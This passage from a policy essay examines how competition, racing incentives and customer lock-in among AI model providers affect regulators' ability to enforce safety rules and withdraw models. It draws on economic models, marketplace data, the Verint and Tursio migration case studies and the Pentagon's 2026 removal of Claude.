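Competition can make developers careless, because a rival may release its model while they are still testing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its safety level is the probability that it succeeds rather than causing a disaster. The teams' enmity towards each other, e, ranges from 0, where they do not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

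If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, n teams settle on

safety level = µ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. A shortcut improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely in a bigger field.

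Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. More teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability matters much more than shortcuts. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take shortcuts in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

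The model also gives regulators a reason not to publish what they learn. With two teams and µ and e both at 1, letting everyone see everyone's capability raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. But according to Gan, hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain in the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). A regulator could perhaps confirm that each firm was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how far the firm had got.

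Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

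Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Each lab will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning. With three labs and Gan's figures, the threshold is 8.3 percent. Under a rule that slows all the labs equally, the threshold is r, or 0.25 percent.

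| Case | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing, κ halved | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent figure from a published scenario and fitted the model to it, so the comparisons between cases are more informative than the risk levels themselves. Going from three labs to two clearly lowers the risk. But lock-in raises κ, a different part of the formula, because a head start is worth more when customers cannot easily move to a later model. If easier switching halved κ, the risk would fall to 49 percent with all three labs still racing, slightly lower than if one lab were removed. A common rule lowers the risk far more than either change, and a few firms could agree on one more easily than many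 could. However, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that labs fear antitrust scrutiny if they cooperate.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, connect lock-in to racing. They list switching costs among the advantages of releasing first, and find that larger first-mover advantages make two competing firms more likely to release too early. Competition can also make firms release too late, if each waits for the other to discover the faults. Their model assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product after the first period. This is much less plausible when customers depend on the product.

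Farrell and Klemperer describe firms offering low opening prices to win customers they can lock in. AI firms can also compete for these customers by releasing models too soon. Entrenchment therefore slows the race only after firms have become entrenched, and a new generation of models may restart it.

### Whether secure customers pay for safety

A provider whose customers cannot easily leave has a steadier income, some of which it could spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines what would lead a provider to spend it that way. Its economic model has one provider and several competing firms that build on the provider's AI, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the travel agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the provider pays nothing directly.

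The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates its own access fee, adds more safety training if it wants to, and decides how much to sell. A safer model saves the firms money, and the provider can take part of that saving as a higher fee, which gives it a reason to invest in safety. The provider's bargaining power is the fraction of the saving it gets.

If ten firms use the model and $1 million of safety training would save each of them $150,000, the training would save them $1.5 million in total. With a bargaining power of 0.5, the provider would recover only $750,000 of that, so it would not do the training, and each firm negotiates alone. With a bargaining power of 0.8, it would recover $1.2 million and would do the training. Tsoy finds that the provider's safety spending generally rises with its bargaining power, the number of client firms, the size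 of the market and the cost of accidents to its clients. The provider may still spend too little, because part of the benefit stays with the clients.

Tsoy adds switching costs when extending the model to several providers. If clients could switch freely, providers would undercut one another until none earned anything, and they would leave the market until one remained. Some switching costs therefore keep rival providers in business. Otherwise, a rival, or an open-weight model that anyone can download, changes the fees but not the amount of safety investment.

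Suppose AI saves each firm $1 million a year, so a provider with a bargaining power of 0.8 charges $800,000. If an open-weight model would save the firm $600,000, the firm and the provider bargain over only the remaining $400,000, and the fee falls to $320,000. With or without that alternative, the safety training adds $150,000 to the amount they divide and raises the fee by $120,000, so the provider makes the same decision about it. A firm that does switch to the open-weight model generally gets less safety training, because it no longer benefits from the provider's work.

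If Tsoy is right, secure customers make a provider richer but don't lead it to spend more on safety voluntarily. The extra income does help it survive a strict rule. Suppose a regulator required $5 million of safety work that protected the public but saved the client firms nothing. Leaving aside other costs, a provider that collected ten fees of $800,000 could pay for it, while one that collected ten fees of $320,000 would have to close. Tsoy also finds that strict standards raise safety investment but can drive a provider out of the market.

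The model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that enforcement is perfect and that the provider does its safety work before negotiating the fee. But the benefits agency has already signed its contract, so further safety work may earn its provider nothing until renewal. Until then, the provider's main commercial reason to keep up standards is the risk of losing the agency, which lock-in reduces.

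### Utilities and banks

Governments have long supervised companies that customers cannot easily leave. An electricity company, for example, often owns the only wires in its district. A public commission typically sets its prices, requires it to serve everyone and allows it a reasonable return, rather than breaking it up. The commission can also let the company charge customers for safety work, and no competitor can undercut those prices.

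Large banks face closer supervision than small ones. Examiners work with them throughout the year, international rules make the biggest ones hold extra capital, and US law requires them to plan for their own orderly bankruptcy. Financial regulators have begun to extend some of this oversight to cloud companies.

Regulators can use this kind of supervision to get a lot of information and many repairs from a company, but removing the company is much harder. In 2020 Pacific Gas and Electric, which supplies much of northern California, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment started. It paid a criminal fine of about $3.5 million, agreed to billions of dollars in compensation and kept supplying electricity, because nobody else could take over at short notice.

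Small banks are easier to replace than AI providers. US regulators can close a failing bank on a Friday and have its customers' accounts open at another bank on Monday, since bank accounts are much alike. Regulators have worse options when a giant bank fails. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS, its main rival, which left Switzerland with one very large bank instead of two. An AI model is harder to hand over than a bank account, so no other provider could be processing the benefits agency's claims by Monday unless the agency had already prepared a second model.

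### The antimonopoly approach

Narechania and Sitaraman, two American law professors, also draw on utility regulation, but they want governments to act before AI companies become entrenched. They suggest barring cloud companies from businesses that build on the cloud. The precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake. They would require any company allowed to stay in both businesses to publish its prices and treat outside customers no worse than its own divisions. A common technical interface would let developers move an application from one provider's model to another's, much as phone customers have the right to keep their numbers when they switch companies. They also propose publicly owned cloud services and user-owned cooperatives.

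Critics of this view cite the Collingridge dilemma to argue against waiting to regulate until the industry has matured, when it will have more political power to delay, weaken or block regulation. They also think that concentration can cause the harms that regulators are trying to prevent. If only one or two models exist for some purpose and they are flawed, every application built on them will have the same flaws, and providers without serious competitors have less reason to fix them. The critics do not claim that competition is sure to solve such problems.

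Narechania and Sitaraman agree with people who favour concentration on one point: a part of the industry that everyone relies on is a useful place to apply rules. For example, a government could hold cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do, which would push them to screen those customers. Narechania and Sitaraman also expect high training costs to leave room for only one or a few foundation models in some fields.

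*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) objects that some market power may be good because it rewards innovation, and that antimonopoly measures could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. That may be so, but innovation is not safety. A more relevant objection, from the race models, is that more frontier developers could mean more haste. This mostly doesn't apply to equal access and a common interface, which make existing providers easier to replace without adding new ones. It applies more to public computing for new developers, although Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can help in some circumstances.

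### Capture and reluctance

Regulatory capture is a danger when a regulator deals with only a few companies. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, especially rules that keep out competitors. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Six companies that can easily agree on a safety accord can agree just as easily on what to ask the government for.

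Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models an official who knows something about a company that the legislature does not. If the company profits from the official's silence, it can reward the official, perhaps with a job later. The legislature can respond by paying officials to reveal what they know or by reducing the profit at stake. Lock-in tends to increase that profit. A provider that earns $5 million a year from captive customers can offer more for an official's silence than one that barely covers its costs.

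A company's support for regulation does not show whether it is trying to capture the regulator. Bueno de Mesquita says in the University of Chicago article that companies may want common rules to reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Stigler would expect them to want rules that their rivals cannot afford. The rule's content is a better clue. A limit on the speed of development burdens the leaders heavily. A testing requirement that costs every provider $10 million takes 1 percent of annual revenue from a provider that earns $1 billion and half from one that earns $20 million.

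Regulation can itself increase market concentration, as Europe's data protection law briefly did in 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that websites' use of outside technology suppliers for European visitors fell by 15 percent in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration rose by 17 percent, though both changes had faded by the end of the year. If AI safety rules had a more lasting effect of this kind, each new requirement would leave fewer alternatives to a provider that the regulator might later have to remove.

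A regulator may also hesitate to punish a company that nobody can replace. In March 2013 Eric Holder, then US attorney general, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because doing so might damage the economy. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute. Even so, a company that suspects officials will hold back has less reason to fear a penalty, and in Burnat and Davidson's model independent audits depend on the penalty to work.

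### Few providers that deployers can replace

Much of this disagreement comes from conflating the number of providers with the difficulty of replacing them. If there were four providers and the benefits agency could switch between any two within three months, the regulator would have only four companies to inspect, and each would know that it could lose its customers. If there were forty providers and every deployer was locked in to one, the regulator would have forty companies to inspect and would still face the agency's $700,000 switching cost whenever it wanted to withdraw a model.

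Having only a few large providers makes it easier to enforce disclosure, testing and most repairs, as long as the regulator can examine the models itself and employs enough people who understand them. Fewer developers would also probably race less, provided that winning does not bring each of them a captive market. The case for a few providers is weakest for restrictions and withdrawals, which depend on deployers being able to switch to another provider. If a single provider were irreplaceable, the regulator would have to treat it like an electricity company, fining it and ordering repairs while the service keeps running. Fines and repair orders may be enough for a leak that engineers can fix in a week, but not for a dangerous fault that nobody knows how to fix.

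## The view that AI users can switch, and what the evidence shows

The discussion of the benefits agency so far assumes that changing provider would cost it $700,000. If the cost were $20,000, lock-in would hardly matter to a regulator. A third view holds that switching usually costs little, because the leading models are close substitutes and users adopt a better one within weeks. On this view, a regulator who withdrew a dangerous model would cause some inconvenience but no crisis.

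AI users have many providers to choose from. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), an OECD policy brief, reports that there were 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period, and the model with the best performance for its price keeps that position for only a few months. These figures do not prove that customers would switch, however.

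### What happens when a better model appears

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to hundreds of models through a single interface. Developers using it can switch models by editing one short piece of text. OpenRouter also publishes each model's usage in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and looked closely at three releases. Each time, use of the new model jumped at once and levelled off within a few weeks, as the third view would predict. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost users, while use of comparable models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta did not visibly change. Two new Google models gained users without any obvious loss of users elsewhere.

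Fradkin also noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is odd if the two are close substitutes. Gemini cost $1.25 per million tokens, compared with $3 for Claude, and scored higher on a coding test (72.9 percent against 60.4 for Claude without its reasoning mode). Claude may have been better in ways the test missed, in which case its users would have chosen it again and were not locked in. Or programmers' tools may have worked better with Claude, or people may have stayed out of habit. The data cannot distinguish these explanations.

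Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the analysis to December 2025 and saw the same thing when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7. They also found rapid turnover. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December accounted for about 60 percent of use, and none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. Closed models still accounted for most use even though open-weight models of similar measured ability cost about 90 percent less, so buyers evidently did not regard the two as interchangeable.

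Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly revenue on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96 percent in a year. Newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the lost share. A leading model's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but does not decline in translation.

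However, a model's share can fall without users leaving, because total spending on OpenRouter grows about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year. Suppose a model earns $100 in a market of $1,000, and a year later earns $92 in a market of $12,000. Its share has dropped from 10 percent to less than 1 percent, but its revenue has fallen by only $8. Zhang and colleagues found that, among leading models still on sale after a year, the typical one earned about 8 percent less than it had soon after launch, or 39 percent less under another definition of a leading model.

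Existing work may tend to stay with its provider while new work goes to whichever model is best at the time. This may explain why Fradkin saw Claude users move mainly to another Claude, while Zhang and colleagues saw rivals take most of the lost share. Zhang and colleagues also found that models lose share within individual applications, not just because older applications fade. That finding is compatible with this explanation, because an application can keep its old tasks on one model and give its new ones to another. Researchers at MIT FutureTech wrote in *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* that they were surprised by how often users stay with older models on OpenRouter, where switching is easy. They suggested that trying out alternatives may be expensive, or that developers may have built their applications around a particular model.

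The disruption from a withdrawal order depends on existing work. In the example, the order would disrupt $92 of business, almost as much as when the model was new, even though the model had nearly vanished from the rankings.

Fast turnover also causes a problem for regulators. If an investigation into a leak took twenty weeks, a typical leading model would have lost three quarters of its share by the end. The regulator would then need to find out whether the newer models leak too.

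### Using several models at once

A deployer that already uses several providers has done part of the work of switching before any order to switch. Fradkin found that popular applications used a mix of models. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most but also sent a lot of traffic to Gemini, DeepSeek and others. But users of these tools can choose their own model, so the mix could come from thousands of programmers who each stick to one.

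Demirer and colleagues studied individual firms using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent to about 50 percent. Most of these firms still relied on a single model for over 90 percent of their use, a pattern Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation.

Even a small second supplier can make it cheaper to leave the first. In the earlier example, the benefits agency cut its cost of leaving from $700,000 to $250,000 by sending a tenth of its claims to a different provider. But many of the firms with two models probably depended on OpenAI for both, because the only widely used models on Azure in those years were OpenAI's.

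Individual users move between chatbots more freely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) bases its main figures on a survey of 237 people in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4 percent had used two or more chatbots in the previous six months, and just over half had used three or more. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible. However, they recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit, and nearly 80 percent of respondents used a chatbot every day, so the result may not hold for the general public.

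The view that AI users can switch fits organisations even less well than individuals. An organisation that changes provider may have to rewrite procedures and retest its systems, while someone who asks Claude for a recipe instead of ChatGPT does not. Habit seems to matter even for individuals. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor.

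Surveys of companies often come from firms with a stake in the results. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic. The survey found that most of the leaders' organisations used several models and that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers.

### Buyers who are missing from the data

OpenRouter's customers chose to buy through a service that makes switching easy. Measuring lock-in by their behaviour is a bit like measuring how often people move house by watching hotel guests. Zhang and colleagues accept that their buyers are the ones most sensitive to price and ability. Large companies with negotiated contracts are absent from the data, and Zhang and colleagues expect firms that have validated a model within their own systems to move more slowly. (Providers' own chatbots are absent too, but there the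 bias probably runs the other way, because a provider usually moves its chatbot's users to a new model as soon as it is released.)

The work on OpenRouter is also unusually easy to check. About half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies is programming, and a programmer can test a new model's output by running the code. The benefits agency would have to check decisions by hand. If a new model wrongly refused one claim in 200, the agency would have to examine about 600 decisions to have a 95 percent chance of catching even one mistake.

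Marketplace data therefore understate lock-in in systems like the agency's, and it is impossible to tell from the data by how much. Two companies' accounts of replacing a model in a working product show more directly what switching involves.

### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, an American customer-service software company, chose a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it approached retirement. Verint had built a question-answering system on the model. The system mainly helps call-centre staff at dozens of companies find answers in reference documents while they talk to customers, and it handles about 5.3 million chats a month across six world regions.

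Verint first vetted models internally for bias, privacy, licensing, running costs and availability where customers needed them. Many failed before anyone had tested their answers. Eleven models remained, from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba.

Verint next checked the format of the models' answers, because its system needs every answer in a strict layout that other software can read. OpenAI's two open-weight models could not produce this layout consistently, so Verint dropped them. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had similar trouble, but adding a few examples to the prompt quickly fixed it.

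Verint then tested accuracy, using an AI model as an automatic grader. Three people graded 146 answers by hand to measure how often the grader was wrong, so that Verint could allow for its mistakes when comparing the candidates. Verint also treated "I don't know" as better than a confident wrong answer, which most automatic graders do not.

Amazon's Nova Micro and Nova Lite and Google's Gemma 3 27B failed because Verint could not be confident that they improved on its old model, Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accurate but too slow, with a median response time of 1.73 seconds on one test, compared with 1.19 seconds for Claude 3 Haiku. Verint also rejected Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because it made unwanted stock phrases such as "according to" more common.

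Of the five remaining models, Claude 4.5 Haiku did best on accuracy, but it was in the highest price tier and unavailable in three of the four regions that Verint compared outside the United States. Qwen3-32B was the only one available in all four, and it was also the cheapest. Verint made it the main replacement and chose Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files, which Qwen3-32B could not do. Verint expected the new arrangement to be cheaper and faster than the old one and at least as good.

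The prompt that Verint had written for Claude carried over well to Nova 2 Lite. Casey and colleagues tried to improve it by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better.

Verint's experience is good evidence for the third view. It moved a large, busy system away from Anthropic, although Anthropic offered a more accurate successor, and it expected to pay less afterwards. But the system was fairly easy to move. It looks up documents and writes answers, usually for staff who can notice mistakes, and Verint had a clear standard to match in the old model's performance. Verint also had much less choice than the size of the market suggests. If a regulator withdrew Qwen3-32B, none of the other four finalists could replace it in every region.

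### Prompts that carry over and prompts that do not

Tursio, whose software turns plain-English questions into database searches, had more trouble. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio built its product on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k in 2023, moved to GPT-4.5-preview when OpenAI retired that model, and moved to GPT-4.1 when OpenAI retired GPT-4.5-preview as well. The original prompts had passed all of Tursio's tests on GPT-4-32k, but they passed only 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5-preview and 98 percent on GPT-4.1. The new models sometimes used column names that didn't exist, for instance, or failed to sort results when a user asked about change "over time". Tursio rewrote the prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

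Tursio's software calls a model 33 times on average to answer one question, so small losses can add up even at a pass rate of 98 percent. If each call failed independently 2 percent of the time, about half of all questions would run into at least one failure. The tests did not measure Tursio's actual failure rate.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months. Tursio then built a set of 110 test questions and a routine for using them, which reduced the time for a migration to a couple of weeks. Much of the work of switching therefore seems to be working out how to test a model, and a deployer does not have to repeat all of that at the next move. However, Tursio moved only between OpenAI models, so its experience does not show how long leaving OpenAI would take.

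Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, tested how well prompts transfer between six open-weight models from four companies. The prompt asked the models to turn programming requests into logical formulas and included worked examples. For each model, they cut the examples down to a minimal version that still produced the right formulas. They then tried each shortened prompt on the other five models, for a total of 30 combinations.

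With randomness in the models' answers turned off, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output. These averaged 78.1 percent accuracy, and eight were perfect. Counting the unusable combinations as zero lowers the average to about 57 percent. One model's shortened prompt worked on none of the others. With some randomness turned on, 28 combinations produced usable output, with similar average accuracy.

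Few deployers trim their prompts this much, and Verint's experience is probably more typical, but deployers have some reason to trim because they pay by the token. Alfageeh and colleagues found that the longer prompts generally transferred better. An agency that saves money by fitting its prompt tightly to one model may therefore find it harder to switch to another.

### Retirement as practice for withdrawal

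Verint and Tursio both had to switch models because one they used was about to become unavailable. No regulator was involved, but an order to withdraw the model would have left them with much the same task. Providers retire models routinely. Casey and colleagues report that Verint, which has more than a dozen products that use language models, has had to replace models roughly every twelve months. Among models on OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically announce a model's retirement eleven months after its launch and stop serving it after sixteen.

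These retirements reduce the true cost of a withdrawal order, because the deployer would have had to move before long anyway. Suppose the benefits agency has to change models every sixteen months, and moving to any new model costs $700,000. An order that forces it to move eight months early wastes half of what it spent on the last move, or $350,000. An order that comes only two months early wastes less than $90,000. An agency that moved this often would probably also get better at it, as Tursio did. And each retirement gives a deployer an occasion to compare providers, which is how Anthropic lost Verint's system.

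But providers give notice before they retire a model. OpenAI gave users of GPT-4-32k a year and users of GPT-4.5-preview three months. A regulator trying to stop an active leak might allow only a week. After a retirement, the provider's other models also stay on sale, often including a successor that behaves similarly. An order covering all of a provider's models would also remove the easiest replacement.

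### Where the cost arises

A deployer builds up several layers of work around a model, and some are much harder to move than others. The table shows what the benefits agency would face at each layer.

| Layer | What the agency must do to move | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Test its instructions on the new model and rewrite those that fail | It has no good set of tests |
| Tuned model | Train the new model on its own past claims, then retest | The provider keeps the old tuned model |
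| Stored memory | Export the model's notes on past cases and convert them | The provider offers no usable export |
| Agent tools | Reconnect the model to the payment and records systems | Mistakes have immediate consequences |
| Security approval | Get the new model cleared to handle claimants' records | Officials need time to check it |
| Cloud contract | Buy from another cloud company, or pay for capacity it no longer uses | The contract has years to run |

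The evidence for easy switching is mostly about prompts rather than tuning, which means training a model further on the deployer's own examples. The provider of a closed model normally keeps the tuned version on its own machines, so a deployer that leaves can take its examples but has to pay for the training again.

Subtle changes in behaviour matter more when models are used as agents, which take actions through other software. The agency may not care if a new model phrases a letter differently, but it will care if the model misreads a reply from the payment system and pays someone twice. The OECD expects that as companies integrate agents more deeply, security worries could raise switching costs and push buyers towards bundles from large technology firms.

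Engineers cannot do much to speed up security approval. Verint's vetting ruled out many models before testing began, and approval is even more demanding for classified systems, as in the Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026. Safety rules can add to the delay. If a regulator required six months of checks before any model could handle claimants' records, the rule would protect claimants from untested models but also make the current model harder to withdraw. The agency could avoid this conflict by getting a second model approved in advance.

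Cloud contracts matter because a cloud company may not sell every model. In late 2025, Google's Gemini models were available only through Google, while OpenAI's were mostly available through OpenAI and Microsoft. A deployer that wanted a different model might therefore have had to deal with a different cloud company. The OECD similarly describes competition among models as lively but sees switching costs as a risk, both in the cloud services that models run on and in the applications built on them.

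### What gateways change

A gateway is software that sits between an application and many models. The application sends every request to the gateway in one standard form, and the gateway passes it to whichever model the deployer has selected. The deployer can also set rules, such as sending simple claims to a cheap model or using a second model when the first is unavailable. OpenRouter runs the best-known public gateway, but a deployer can also build its own. OpenRouter reported in August 2026 that its traffic exceeded 10 trillion tokens a day, from over 400 models (OpenRouter, 2026).

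The 19 August announcement confirmed that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter. It did not include a price, and the sale was expected to close within weeks. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) put the price at more than $7 billion, and Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, put it at $8 billion. A funding round only months earlier had reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion. Stripe evidently expects many customers to want easy access to competing models.

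Gateways make it easy to change the connection to a model, but they leave most of the other layers unchanged. Vonk (2026), in *Dependency only becomes lock-in when you cannot switch*, observes that people who claim they could change models in a day are usually thinking only of getting the new model to respond. They still have to find out whether its answers are good enough. Even switching to another supplier of the same model may require retesting. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that companies hosting the same open-weight model differ in price, speed, reliability and answer quality.

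Vonk adds that a gateway moves dependence to a different company instead of removing it. OpenRouter promises that Stripe's ownership will not affect how it routes requests, but the company has a commercial interest in reassuring customers. A deployer that relies on a gateway also needs to know how quickly it could replace the gateway.

Gateways could help a regulator enforce a withdrawal order, because an operator that blocked a model would cut off every application that reached it through the gateway. But automatic switching could create a new privacy risk. If the benefits agency's gateway automatically sent claims to the next model on its list after the order, Friday's payments would go out on time, but claimants' records would pass through a model the agency might never have tested for leaks.

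## Two forced removals of AI models in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice forced organisations to stop using Claude models that worked and that Anthropic was still willing to supply, whereas Verint and Tursio had to replace models that their providers were retiring. The Defense Department took about seven months to remove Claude from its own systems. A Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two new models for all customers worldwide within hours. These are the closest things so far to tests of whether a government can remove a model in use, though neither department was a safety regulator acting on a proven danger.

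### The dispute over Claude's limits

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Claude became part of American defence work. Defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Contractors also built Claude into products for the military, including Maven, a Palantir system for analysing intelligence.

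Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. It called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights and said that, as far as it knew, the two limits had never affected a government mission.

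The department held that the military decides how to use its equipment, within the law, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. It was also understandably worried about having to depend on the company for exceptions. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to it.

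On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. A government that can't easily leave a supplier can therefore compel the supplier to serve it, an option the benefits agency lacks. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and he eventually chose to drop the company.

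| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses the new terms |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the military; Hegseth announces the designation |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 5 March | The department's chief information officer orders Claude's removal within 180 days |
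| 26 March | A federal court in California suspends the orders against Anthropic |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 10 September | Michael says that about 90 percent of the move is complete |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the parallel designation |
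| By 5 October | The Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

### Seven months to leave

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not yet know what it had built on Claude.

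The military needed much longer. Its 180 days ran out at the beginning of September. On 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The process took a little over seven months, about one month more than the department had allowed.

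Accounts of when Maven stopped using Claude conflict. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but BBC sources said Claude was still in Maven around the end of that month. Both could be true if the main functions moved early and some smaller ones moved later, though Michael had an interest in making the move sound easy. If he was right, and "months ago" meant at least two, Maven's move took no more than about four and a half months. If the BBC's sources were right, Maven, the most important system, was among the last to change.

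Seven months is therefore a rough guide to how long a deeply integrated deployer needs. It may be too high, because a department given six months has little reason to finish early. It may also be too low for other deployers, because the Pentagon's leaders badly wanted to leave Anthropic and other suppliers were eager to replace it. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes generals calling start-ups such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees, to ask for demonstrations. Second Front, which helps technology firms meet the requirements for secure military networks, also reported a surge in demand, which suggests that some of the work of switching was getting new suppliers approved.

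The Pentagon could also keep using Claude during the switch to other providers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took. Trump had threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A provider could not offer such a transition if it were going bankrupt or if its model were too dangerous to keep running.

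In March the department called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, then kept using Claude for a seven-month transition. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Officials may never have thought Claude was dangerous, or they may have thought so but depended on it too much to stop at once. If a similar deployer discovered a real danger, it might have to tolerate it for months or accept a sudden loss of service.

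The government also made exceptions. In April, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. White House officials discussed further collaboration with Amodei that month. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the later Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The government seems to have been most willing to overlook the ban where other suppliers could not easily match what Anthropic offered.

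### What contractors had to work out

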